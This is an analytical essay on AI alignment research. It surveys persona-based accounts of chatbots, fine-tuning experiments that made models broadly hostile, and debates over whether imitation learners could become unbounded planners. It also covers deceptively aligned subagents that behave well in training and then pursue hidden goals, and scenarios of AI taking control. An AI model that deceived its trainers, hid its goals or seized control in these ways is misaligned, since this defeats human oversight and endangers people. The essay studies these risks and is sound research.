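In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the simulator idea into an account of present-day chatbots. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Post-training, the further training that turns the model into a chatbot, then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel, but are more hesitant about attributing goals to the underlying model.

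Their account leaves open whether anything other than the Assistant has goals, and they compare several possibilities:

| View | Where goals could come from | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters. The model runs them without aims of its own | Yes |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not entirely |
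| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor stays faithful to the part |
| Narrative | The direction of the story that the Assistant is in | No |
| Masked shoggoth | The model itself, whose goals may be alien | No |

(A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft.)

On the router view, a system can behave as if it had a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know about them, but the system would still be deceiving its users.

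Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect goals to come mainly from characters. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character is a simple way to produce the behaviour developers reward. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Both reasons could weaken if developers do much more post-training or train models for work unlike anything people do. They had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an informal impression.

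Some philosophers are much less hesitant about attributing goals to these systems. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They infer a whole network of mental states from observations of what it does, and they criticise sceptics who dismiss such systems as "just" one thing or another. Even if they are right, the agent could be the Assistant, an actor playing it or the underlying model, and these might have different values.

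### When narrow training changes a whole character

The best evidence for the character account comes from experiments in which training a model on one narrow task changed its behaviour in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some about wanting to dominate humans. The original model gave none.

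Marks and colleagues explain this by considering what kind of character would write such code. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning, and a malicious assistant would be 50 times as likely to hide a flaw. After three examples, the odds in favour of malice are

50³ / 999 ≈ 125 to 1.

If the user had asked for insecure code, well-meaning and malicious assistants would both provide it, so providing it would not change the odds that the assistant is malicious. Consistent with this, when researchers used similar training examples but changed the prompts to request insecure code, the model did not become broadly hostile.

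By this calculation, the malicious explanation should have been almost certain after 6,000 examples, but in actual training the model still answered most questions normally. This may be partly because other characters also fit the examples, such as a careless assistant or one who is malicious only about code.

Researchers have also looked for these character traits inside models. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was stronger in versions with this broad hostility. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it.

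Chen and colleagues (2025) studied traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they took the difference between a model's average internal activity when it showed the trait and when it didn't. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and moving the activity along it made the model show more of the trait. When they trained models on various kinds of flawed data, the shift in activity along each direction correlated strongly with the change in that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

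This is good evidence that training can change a character through concepts the model also uses to understand other characters. In the insecure-code experiment, the changed goals also persisted across topics. But a model that had learned to play a nastier assistant would show the same results, because the researchers were still questioning the assistant and did not check whether its goals affected anything outside that role.

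The character need not come from a real person either. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training would have rewarded it. The model was probably completing a familiar kind of story. Nothing suggests that it would act to obtain paperclips, so it appears to have represented the goal without having it.

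### Do models have preferences outside the role?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked a range of language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. They were less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Consistent survey answers are some evidence of stable preferences, but a model that must choose between two outcomes will produce an answer even when it has no preference. The answers can also depend on wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the results of survey-style tests of models' cultural values were unstable when they changed how they presented the questions. Even perfectly consistent answers might belong to a character the model is portraying, just as a novelist could answer a survey consistently as one of her characters.

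Marks and colleagues report a test that comes closer to separating the model from its role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposes two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, which makes the chance of heads about 99% if only those two outcomes are counted.

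The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of five tasks that the Assistant likes and five that it dislikes, assigning the liked task to heads in half of them. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. The pretrained model from which Anthropic built it usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

The Assistant isn't speaking at this point, and its preferences can't affect how a coin lands. If the model merely represented those preferences, they should have almost no effect on its output here, so the large effect suggests an operative goal. In a related case, Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it, and changed the subject every time.

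But nothing in the experiment blocked the model's preferred task, so it doesn't show that the model would find another way to get it. The underlying model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned that stories tend to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues think that more than one view in their table can explain the result.

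Other behaviour suggests that any such preferences mostly don't extend beyond conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A model with strong goals of its own would presumably pursue them outside conversations at least some of the time, but post-trained models mostly behave like pretrained ones there.

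### Why chatbots are poor evidence about pure imitators

Nearly all of these experiments used post-trained models, so chatbots can have preferences that pure imitation would not have produced. The coin experiment is some evidence for this, since the pretrained model lacked the preference. However, the experiment tested the preferences of one Assistant, and a pretrained model might have preferences that nobody thought to test.

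The evidence about internal activity is more mixed. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already existed in the pretrained versions of their models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. This suggests that post-training selected something the models had already learned through imitation. Other researchers have found features that exist only after post-training. In one study these made up less than 1% of all features, but a small share can still matter a lot, and some of the new ones are involved in refusing requests.

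Marks and colleagues also warn that features a model learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret. If so, current methods would miss some of what post-training adds and make the finished model look more like an imitator than it is.

A pretrained model is no longer a clean comparison either, because recent training text includes conversations with earlier chatbots and many discussions of AI behaviour. A model that imitates this text is partly imitating those chatbots, as well as people's fears and hopes about AI. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

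A better test would take a model trained only on text from before chatbots became common and train it further to copy Ann, without any rewards. Researchers could then ask it to continue a stranger's account of a coin flip in which one outcome would please Ann and the other would not. If it favoured the outcome Ann would like, imitation training alone would have made her preferences influence its output even when it was not playing Ann. Researchers could then block that outcome and see whether the model looked for another way to bring it about.

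## Whether an imperfect copy of a planner would be dangerous

A program that plans only because it copies Ann's planning may still plan a little differently from her. Most copying errors, such as preferring the wrong seat, would do little harm. But some small errors would have large effects, for example if the program learned how Ann pursues her aims but not when she would stop.

### Planning without a limit

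Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives a short argument for worrying about this:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process behind those decisions, which involves planning.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan towards ends that people don't share. Such a planner would probably also seek things that are useful for almost any end, such as money or control, and so be dangerous.

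Networks that copied chess engines are good evidence that a copy of a planner will plan, though networks that copied people are weaker evidence. The copy will almost certainly be inexact, but it is doubtful that inexact planning would therefore be dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or for whom there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. The AI might infer the same planning process without the limit.

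Suppose Ann looks one year ahead when she books. An airline offers her a lifetime membership that costs $500 and saves $50 a year. She declines because she would lose $450 over that year. A program that counts savings forever would buy the membership, because the savings exceed the price after ten years. This would only annoy Ann, but the program would count every other benefit forever too. If it calculated that keeping control of her account would save her an extra $1 a month, that saving would eventually outweigh any one-off cost of doing so.

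Suppose Ann doesn't care about savings beyond $1,000 a year. Offered a guaranteed $500 or a 1% chance of $1 million, she takes the $500, because the gamble is worth only 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 to her. A program that copies her but lacks this limit values the gamble at $10,000 and takes it. On ordinary bookings, where the savings are tens of dollars, Ann and the program would always agree.

A learner might drop the limit on human planning because a planner without one is simpler to describe. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen first took Krueger to mean human-like planning towards slightly wrong goals, which Cohen didn't think would cause a catastrophe. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, which he presumed was simpler. It may be simpler to describe, but planning further ahead also takes more computation. A bounded planner might therefore be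 easier for a network of limited size to run, unless the network has learned shortcuts for judging long-term results.

Krueger gives three reasons why the problem might not arise. First, the person may know things the AI can't see, and then the AI's best way to predict her may be very different from her own planning. If Ann takes the Thursday train to visit a sick relative whom the records never mention, the AI can only learn that she travels on Thursdays. Second, mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless. Third, designers could restrict the AI to models that can't plan, though the copy would then lose much of its ability to handle new situations. Krueger was very unsure how much the problem mattered.

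### The case that a good copy is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitation learner that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell from a person. Since training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain each step carefully.

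Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible. They then answer six opposing arguments, which they paraphrase.

In one version of Krueger's argument, "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator that observes people doing something well might therefore model them as doing it optimally, and the optimal way to do almost anything may include taking control of the world to ensure success.

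They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. In a few contexts, every recorded action might happen to be optimal. But a model that represented people as perfect optimisers there would still have to represent them as ordinary people everywhere else, which makes it more complicated than a model that represents them as ordinary people throughout. A dataset of only optimal actions would remove the need for this extra complexity, but people can't generally recognise optimal actions, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble one.

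Cohen and Hutter also object that the argument rests on a confusion between two senses of competence. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense. The other sense is optimal behaviour, which would include taking over the world to make sure that the paper succeeds, and no human has ever behaved that way.

### How much evidence the records contain

This reply works only if enough recorded decisions distinguish a person from an unbounded planner. Suppose the description of the unbounded planner is 10 bits shorter than an accurate description of Ann. A learner that halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit of its description begins with odds of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of the unbounded planner.

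Now suppose Ann makes *n* decisions on which the two models disagree, and each time she does something to which the accurate model gave probability 0.9 and the unbounded planner gave 0.5. Each decision multiplies the odds in favour of the accurate model by 1.8, so the odds in favour of the unbounded planner fall to 1,024 / 1.8ⁿ.

| Decisions that separate the models | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for the unbounded planner |
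| 6 | 30 to 1 for the unbounded planner |
| 12 | 1.1 to 1 for the accurate model |
| 24 | about 1,300 to 1 for the accurate model |

If Ann does the unexpected thing one time in ten, as the accurate model predicts, it still takes only about 19 decisions on average to make the odds even. If the models differ on only one booking in a hundred, about 1,900 bookings would be enough.

But if no recorded decision distinguishes them, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many records there are. We can't tell from a million bookings with savings of $20 or $50 whether Ann stops caring at $1,000. We could learn something about her horizon from her refusal of the lifetime membership, but only if someone had offered it to her.

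In the 2019 discussion, Cohen also put his reply to Krueger in Bayesian terms. He argued that if Ann were a superhuman planner with almost any goal, she would have done something dangerous by now. She hasn't, so the learner would immediately reject every model in which she is a superhuman planner. Krueger called this "a very good argument" and said he was still working out how decisive it was.

The argument works well against a model in which Ann has superhuman abilities. It works less well against one in which she has unlimited aims and ordinary abilities, because that Ann would also spend her days booking trains, having no realistic way to take over anything. In the accurate model, her quiet life results from her aims rather than her limited abilities. Small choices provide some evidence of limited aims, since people turn down promotions and retire early when they could earn more. However,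 a learner would have to extrapolate a long way from such choices to what Ann would do if she could run a thousand copies of herself.

The records can also omit some of what people value. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a little data is enough to show that people pursue goals, but fully describing their values takes far more. For example, the people being copied might care about having real experiences but never have had a reason to show it. The copy might then put everyone in a virtual world without telling them.

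In the earlier example of the clerk and the first request in euros, which illustrated a theorem by Cohen and colleagues, the odds stay exactly the same. But the program that switches to maximising reward is longer than the one that always follows the rules, so it starts with a much lower probability, and an imitator acting alone would rarely follow it.

This is also why Cohen and Hutter expect a learner to reject a model that treats people as optimisers only in special contexts. Krueger's planner would be harder to reject because it needs no special contexts. It leaves something out of the accurate model, so it starts ahead. The argument is therefore strongest if some simple planner without limits would agree with people throughout the records, and nobody has shown that one would. (An imitator that asks for help, such as the one designed by Cohen and colleagues, would refer some disputed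 choices to Ann, provided it still considered the accurate model plausible.)

### Learning in jumps

The odds calculation describes a learner that keeps every model and reweights them all after each observation. Krueger was instead thinking of a neural network, which he suggested learns through a series of "aha" moments, when it finds a general explanation for much of its data, and memorises whatever the explanation doesn't cover. It might discover planning in one such moment and only later learn the limits and habits of human planning. In between, there could be a dangerous period when it can plan but doesn't yet plan like a person.

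Cohen and Hutter consider a related idea, which they don't attribute to Krueger, that a messy learning system might credit a wrong explanation because it is very similar to a right one. They reply that the credit an explanation gets in training depends on how well it fits the data, not on how well similar explanations fit. If a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learner will probably make it.

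This argument is convincing when the records show that the change is an improvement. Training will push the network toward a shorter horizon if Ann has turned down several lifetime memberships, but log loss creates no such pressure if nobody has ever offered her one.

The dangerous period also matters only if the system can act during it. In ordinary behavioural cloning, the network takes no actions during training, so the danger would arise only if designers stopped training too soon and released the result. With DAgger the risk is greater, because a half-trained copy has to act so that the person can correct it. In 2019, Cohen expected that strong optimisation and a penalty on computing resources would remove unwanted planners, as long as people saw only the finished product.

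Another participant worried about what further training would do after the first planner forms in the network. It could make the planner's values more human, or it could make the planner better at working out what a human would do. The participant thought the second more likely. That would produce an upstream optimiser, a system with somewhat random values of its own that imitates people well as a means to some other end.

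Cohen replied with a formal result about a predictor that always uses the most probable model given its data. If the predictor gives the true model some probability above zero at the start, its predictions will eventually come within any chosen margin of the truth, even for events far in the future. The result doesn't specify how long this takes, and a trained network isn't a predictor of this kind. Cohen accepted that scaled-up versions of current methods could produce unwanted optimisers.

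### A plan that nothing carries out

Several of the other arguments involve a part of the network gaining control of the whole. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. In the version that Cohen and Hutter answer, the part of the system that does this reasoning then discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and takes control.

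One objection is that a predictor needs to simulate human reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, so it has no obvious use for a planner that would seize every available resource.

Their more basic objection is that a planning subroutine only produces a plan. It receives a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and it returns the actions to take. If the goal is to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money from a bank account, the subroutine returns a list of emails and payments, but no computers get made unless something carries out that list.

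The one exception would be a subroutine whose available actions were writing particular values into the computer's own memory, since it would carry out its plan just by returning it. Cohen and Hutter see no reason to expect this, because simulating a human never requires a planner to work with those actions.

This is a good answer to the idea that planning ability is dangerous wherever it occurs in a network, but it doesn't answer Krueger's concern, which is about a faulty planner that produces the system's own actions. When the booking program works out what Ann would do next, other software carries out the result with her bank card. If the program's copy of her planning lacks one of her limits, the software will carry out a plan that ignores that limit.

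### A subagent that waits for training to end

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisation describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter set out how this might happen in an imitation learner:

1. The network contains a subagent, a part that chooses outputs to serve a goal of its own.
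2. The subagent believes that it is in a program on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. (Parameters are the numbers that determine what a network computes.)
3. It therefore makes the network imitate people well during training, which protects the parameters that encode its goal.
4. Once people put the network to use, the subagent acts on its goal.

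During training, this network could match the records as well as an honest imitator. The 2019 paper claims only that deceptive alignment might happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that its examples involve reinforcement learners. They give two more reasons to doubt that the argument applies to imitation learners.

First, the subagent does not need the beliefs in step 2. It helps the network predict human actions, and it can treat each prediction as a separate task in a small world that ends when the computation ends. It receives information about the outside world but never observes its own choices changing anything there. It would also have to regard some future version of the network as itself, but planning algorithms can work well without representing what they are.

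An imitation learner could therefore do without such beliefs, but it may still acquire them. If it is trained on human writing, its training data includes a great deal about how people train and use neural networks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated, or possibly even trained, and adjust their behaviour. This evidence applies less directly to a pure imitator, because developers usually train the AI systems studied with rewards as well.

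Cohen and Hutter's other reason is that training would erode the subagent. The network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent only approves the subimitator's answer. Replacing the subagent with a fixed "yes" would produce the same predictions and free its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. Even a superintelligent subagent couldn't control how training changed its many parameters, because it could only choose whether to approve.

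They admit that this "is not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design. Some networks use the same parameters at several stages of computation, so the subagent and the subimitator could share parameters. The argument then applies directly only to parameters that belong to the subagent alone.

If the subagent lies entirely inside the subimitator, all its parameters also help predict people. Cohen and Hutter still expect the subagent to degrade. They imagine a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If training continues with only pictures, the network will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists, even though it uses the same parameters for both tasks.

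This is plausible for a complicated skill. But the machinery for planning would survive, because the network needs it to predict people who plan. Training might have little to erode except the subagent's goal and its decision to wait. Log loss changes only parameters that affect the predictions, so it may not correct a goal that has no effect on them during training. Many training methods also shrink every parameter slightly at each step. At 0.01% per step, an unused parameter falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 50,000. But if the parameter also helps to predict Ann, log loss will keep restoring it.

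A participant in the 2019 discussion similarly argued that training might make a deceptive system cleverer without changing its values, because the system's behaviour in training depends on its guess about what training rewards. Cohen and Hutter say their argument about idle parts still applies once the values have settled in this way. The effect they describe probably does make a long wait less likely, but how much less depends on details that vary between networks.

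### Attention, hostile hypotheses and story characters

The remaining arguments are more speculative. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that very good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, and that the part making those decisions would have the goal of predicting accurately. It might then try to take over the world to get more resources for prediction. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would learn a simple model in which its choices affect only the current computation. A model in which they also affect the Earth would be more complex, and nothing in the part's experience would favour it. The reply assumes that computers don't accidentally leak effects into the outside world, an assumption that is very likely true in normal use.

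Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, hoping that someone's predictor will simulate them. After matching human behaviour for a long time, these beings could insert well-timed "mistakes" that lead people to build an AI serving the beings' interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would first have to pick our world from the many worth exploiting. A hypothesis that picks our world from the same range without mentioning any beings explains the data equally well and is simpler. Christiano thinks his argument could be correct for the systems we will actually build, but considers this unlikely.

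The story-character argument comes from a 2022 piece of fiction by Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator of human text infers that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story until it has taken over the world. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation of the story wouldn't contain a working plan. This reply is strong for extinction but weaker for lesser harms, since human authors do know how to write a threatening email, and an agent with an email account could send it.

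### What people would do with total power

Critics object most strongly to the opening claim that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. When Grilo (2024) shared *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but found the argument weak. He said no one has taken control because no one has been able to, and that we have "zero data" on what a person would do with such power. Ann's records have the same gap, because we can't tell from them whether she leads a quiet life by choice.

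Grilo replied that few people want that much power. Someone given $10 million would have little reason to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because the extra money would add little to their happiness. A good imitator would copy this attitude. A sudden rise to power would also be very unlike the human behaviour it imitates, and there would be many other imitators to limit what it could do.

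Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably avoid very large risks. But he thought people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster, and he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Neither of them cited evidence about how people would choose, so these figures are guesses.

Barnett himself thinks imitators are safe because they probably won't have godlike powers. He points out that this is different from having safe motives. Many things are safe because they are weak, and this kind of safety would disappear if designers found a way to make imitators much more powerful.

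His objection weakens the claim about extinction less. Even if many people would seize total control, few of them would then want everyone dead. As Grilo noted, people often seek power because they want praise, which requires other people to be alive. Barnett was also fairly confident that few would want extinction, though he stressed that he was extrapolating. Cohen and Hutter's argument gives much less reason to rule out a copy that takes control and keeps its subjects alive.

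Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want human extinction, or at least the deaths of a large part of humanity, and that someone could train an AI to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, given that Gemini cost about $630 million, and that most people who call for a smaller population wouldn't kill anyone to achieve it. Even so, imitation learning offers no protection if the demonstrator wants a catastrophe, because the training method is the same whoever the demonstrator is.

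The disagreement had not narrowed by 2026. In the discussion of Byrnes's post *why we should expect ruthless sociopath asi*, two participants guessed how a person would behave with secure, permanent control of an obedient AI, which nobody has ever had. One thought that most of history was full of ruthlessness, but expected that such a person would probably treat others well, because kindness would require almost no sacrifice and past rulers had always had to fear losing power. The other trusted powerful people so little that they would prefer human extinction caused by a paperclip-maximizing AI.

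### People in extreme situations

Even a copy of a person with little power could behave badly in a strange enough situation. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposed recording a household of people at a computer and running very many fast copies of them, which might stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The commenter shminux replied that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others but often stop being benign in unusual circumstances, and that a large group of powerful copies might quickly turn against real humans. Wei Dai shared the concern.

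Dai asked what the copies would do in situations the household had never faced. A copy might invent a childhood memory when someone asked for one, then realise the memory was false and panic. A copy that managed other copies might work out that it was a copy too, or develop ambitions to reshape the world.

Cohen thought these possibilities worth considering but minor compared with the usual risks from AI. If the household were well adjusted, he didn't expect everyone to die, however strange things became for the copies. He suggested asking whether the real people would try to take over the world if they were called in to choose the next action. This test is sensible for odd messages, because designers can show them to the household, but less useful for total power, because designers can only ask people to imagine having it.

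He also thought that moderate errors in copying values would be tolerable, because only an extreme error would produce a model in which people are completely indifferent to human life. People also pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and their copies should do the same. This is reassuring only if the copies keep that laziness, and Krueger worries that a learner might lose this kind of limit.

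Cohen added that operators could control the copies with rewards and punishments, since they would decide what the copies observed. Dai wasn't convinced that the operators could do this without starting a war they might lose. Maintaining power over so many copies could also corrupt the operators' values, which would make the extreme situation dangerous for the real people as well.

### Predicting people without copying their drives

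Cohen also co-wrote *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio and colleagues again warn that imitation may give human drives to systems with superhuman capabilities. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view of accurate copies, because a system that far exceeds people in ability is no longer an accurate copy.

Their remedy is the Scientist AI described earlier, a predictor that treats most text as evidence about the person who wrote it. If Ann writes that the first train is always late, the predictor records that Ann said so and estimates separately whether the train is late. The predictor is never rewarded during training for the effects its predictions have when people use them.

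Under certain assumptions, training is provably unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, because each would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. For example, if a disaster required 30 independent errors and each had a probability of one half, only about one predictor in a billion would make them all.

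Krueger's argument suggests how this assumption could fail for an imitation learner. A single planner with one missing limit might make all 30 errors at once, and if it were also simple to describe, it wouldn't be rare. Such a planner is less likely to determine the answers of the predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues, because that predictor's task is to estimate what is true. But the predictor would still have to model people who plan, so it could wrongly predict, as in Krueger's example, that Ann would buy the lifetime membership.

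## When the copy must do more than the person

Even an accurate and harmless copy of Ann would book trips only about as well as Ann does, and people also want AI systems to do work that no person can do, such as finding a treatment that every researcher has missed. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an early statement of this limit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They agreed that an agent that imitates well-meaning people closely enough should be well-meaning too, but noted that a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates.

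If the copy's probabilities π(a) equal the person's probabilities d(a), then for any score r

Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ d(a) r(a).

The copy's average on every possible score equals the person's. This includes scores that measure harm, so the equality that limits the copy's skill also makes it as safe as the person. Anyone who wants a copy to outperform the person has to give up part of the equality or find a way to get more out of the same behaviour.

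Leike and colleagues doubted that imitation could compete with other methods in the long run, though they thought imitation learners might make useful research assistants in the meantime. They preferred to learn a reward from people's feedback and train an agent to maximise it, because they assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

### Speed and numbers

A copy is generally limited to what the person can do, but it can act faster and more consistently, and designers can run many copies at once.

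A copy of a researcher that runs 100 times as fast could finish a year's thinking in under four days. The gain is smaller if the work has to wait for something else. If a tenth of a project's original time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, the copy finishes the project only about nine times as fast.

A thousand copies of the researcher could read a thousand papers in the time she needs for one. But they share her blind spots, so their agreement is little better evidence than one copy's opinion. Running copies faster or in greater numbers doesn't require a score for good behaviour, but it does put them in situations the person never faced, which was Wei Dai's worry about the household of copied people.

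### Outplaying the players in the records

If people make different mistakes, a system that learns from all of them can do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first prove that faithful copying isn't enough. A learner that matches the average of several players' probabilities gets the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's. (The proof assumes that each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.)

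The learner has to favour its most likely move. Language models have a setting for this called temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples moves according to its predicted probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

Suppose each player finds the right move in some position half the time and otherwise picks one of five blunders at random, so each blunder has a 10% chance. A faithful copy plays the right move half the time, while a copy at low temperature always plays it. This works even if all the records come from one player, as long as her mistakes are scattered. But if 60% of players make the same blunder, the low-temperature copy makes it every time.

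Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small networks to predict the text of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers rated each network from 300 games against three levels of the engine Stockfish.

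At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1,500. A player with that rating should score about 95% against one rated 1,000 and 76% against one rated 1,300. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The third network did not outplay the players it imitated, and the researchers attribute this to less varied data.

This is good evidence that averaging can remove individual errors, but averaging can't supply an idea that hardly anyone has. Leike and colleagues wanted agents that could find solutions like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. A majority vote among human players would have rejected it.

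Averaging is also riskier for values than for chess, because an unusual chess move is often a mistake, while an unusual moral judgement may be right. If 60% of the clerks in the records approve refunds for their friends and 40% refuse, a faithful copy refuses 40% of the time, while a low-temperature copy approves every refund. The low-temperature copy then favours friends more consistently than the clerks did as a group, even though nobody has written down that favouritism is good.

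A learner can also outperform its demonstrator by exploring. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that encourages a learner to explore where it is uncertain as well as to stay close to the demonstrator. The paper acknowledges that the method beats demonstrators partly because the test tasks happen to reward novelty. If Ann's booking program were given the same preference for novelty, which would come from its designers and not from Ann, it might discover the night bus, but it would also have a reason to try the fraudulent ticket site.

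### Wyeth's case for copying a researcher

The researcher Cole Wyeth thinks speed could be enough. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he proposes building a faithful copy of a person who could then work on AI safety much faster than people can. Together with a shorter statement of his view, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a computer ran an emulation of someone's brain, the emulation would usually care about the original person, and in some cases their aims would match almost perfectly. A faster mind can therefore share a slower person's values.
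2. An AI that serves a person well in many different situations needs a very detailed model of her. Wyeth suspects that this model would have to become an emulation, even inside an assistance agent.
3. An assistance agent must also care about the person it models, which is hard to arrange. An imitation learner just runs the model, so it acts on her values in the way she does.
4. If nobody can scan her brain, a program could build up the copy gradually from her behaviour and other measurements.
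5. The finished copy could run faster as computers improved, and help to solve the problems that remain.

The first premise rests largely on Wyeth's belief that, as an emulation, he would not scheme against his original, although he accepts that mistreatment could turn an emulation against anyone. The second is a conjecture, and he discusses possible exceptions, such as parents who care about their children without being copies of them. The third is the most attractive part of the argument, but it requires the program to run only a model of the person.

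Wyeth considers this the crux, because predicting someone can be harder than simulating her. A simulation of Ann only has to make one choice, while a predictor has to give a probability for every choice, including the rare ones. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% by repeated simulation would take about 100,000 runs. Training might therefore favour a predictor that is cleverer than Ann, and such a predictor would be the upstream optimiser that Yudkowsky warned about.

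Wyeth accepts this reasoning but thinks designers could make the prediction easier. They could give the learner recordings of Ann's brain activity, which would leave little doubt about what she was about to do. If a choice is certain, predicting it takes no more work than simulating it. The designers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the learner couldn't read off a decision she had already made. He would also start from an untrained network, so that a failed copy would probably not be much cleverer than the person.

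In a note he added later, Wyeth calls the outside world the biggest obstacle. If the recordings leave out something Ann reacts to, such as a message from the airline, the learner has to predict both Ann and the airline, which requires abilities she lacks. He isn't sure how hard it would be to build an environment that avoids this.

Wyeth also expects pure imitation to fall behind systems trained with rewards, by more than a constant factor. His plan works best if people pause the more dangerous methods. Otherwise the copy must learn to improve itself without losing its values, which he considers very hard.

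Commenters on the proposal objected that individual people may have dangerously bad values, and that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history. Another participant agreed that emulations would require a plan for these risks but expected people to put enormous effort into one before the technology arrived.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doubts that the copy could do the research. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that imitation can capture what a person knows on a given day but not how she learns over months:

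1. Long research changes how a person thinks. She develops new concepts and then builds others on top of them, which is different from collecting facts.
2. This happens because a learning process makes lasting changes in her brain. In an artificial network, the equivalent is a change to its parameters, also called weights.
3. After imitation training, a language model's weights are normally fixed. It can respond to new text only through temporary activity inside the network.
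4. A fixed network of practical size can't use that temporary activity to reproduce millions of steps of another learning process. The only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it.
5. A system that runs the process is learning by that process's own rule, so it is no longer doing imitation learning.

The fourth premise would not apply to an ideal predictor whose hypotheses included every possible computer program, because one of those programs would be the learning process itself. A real network covers a far smaller range of programs.

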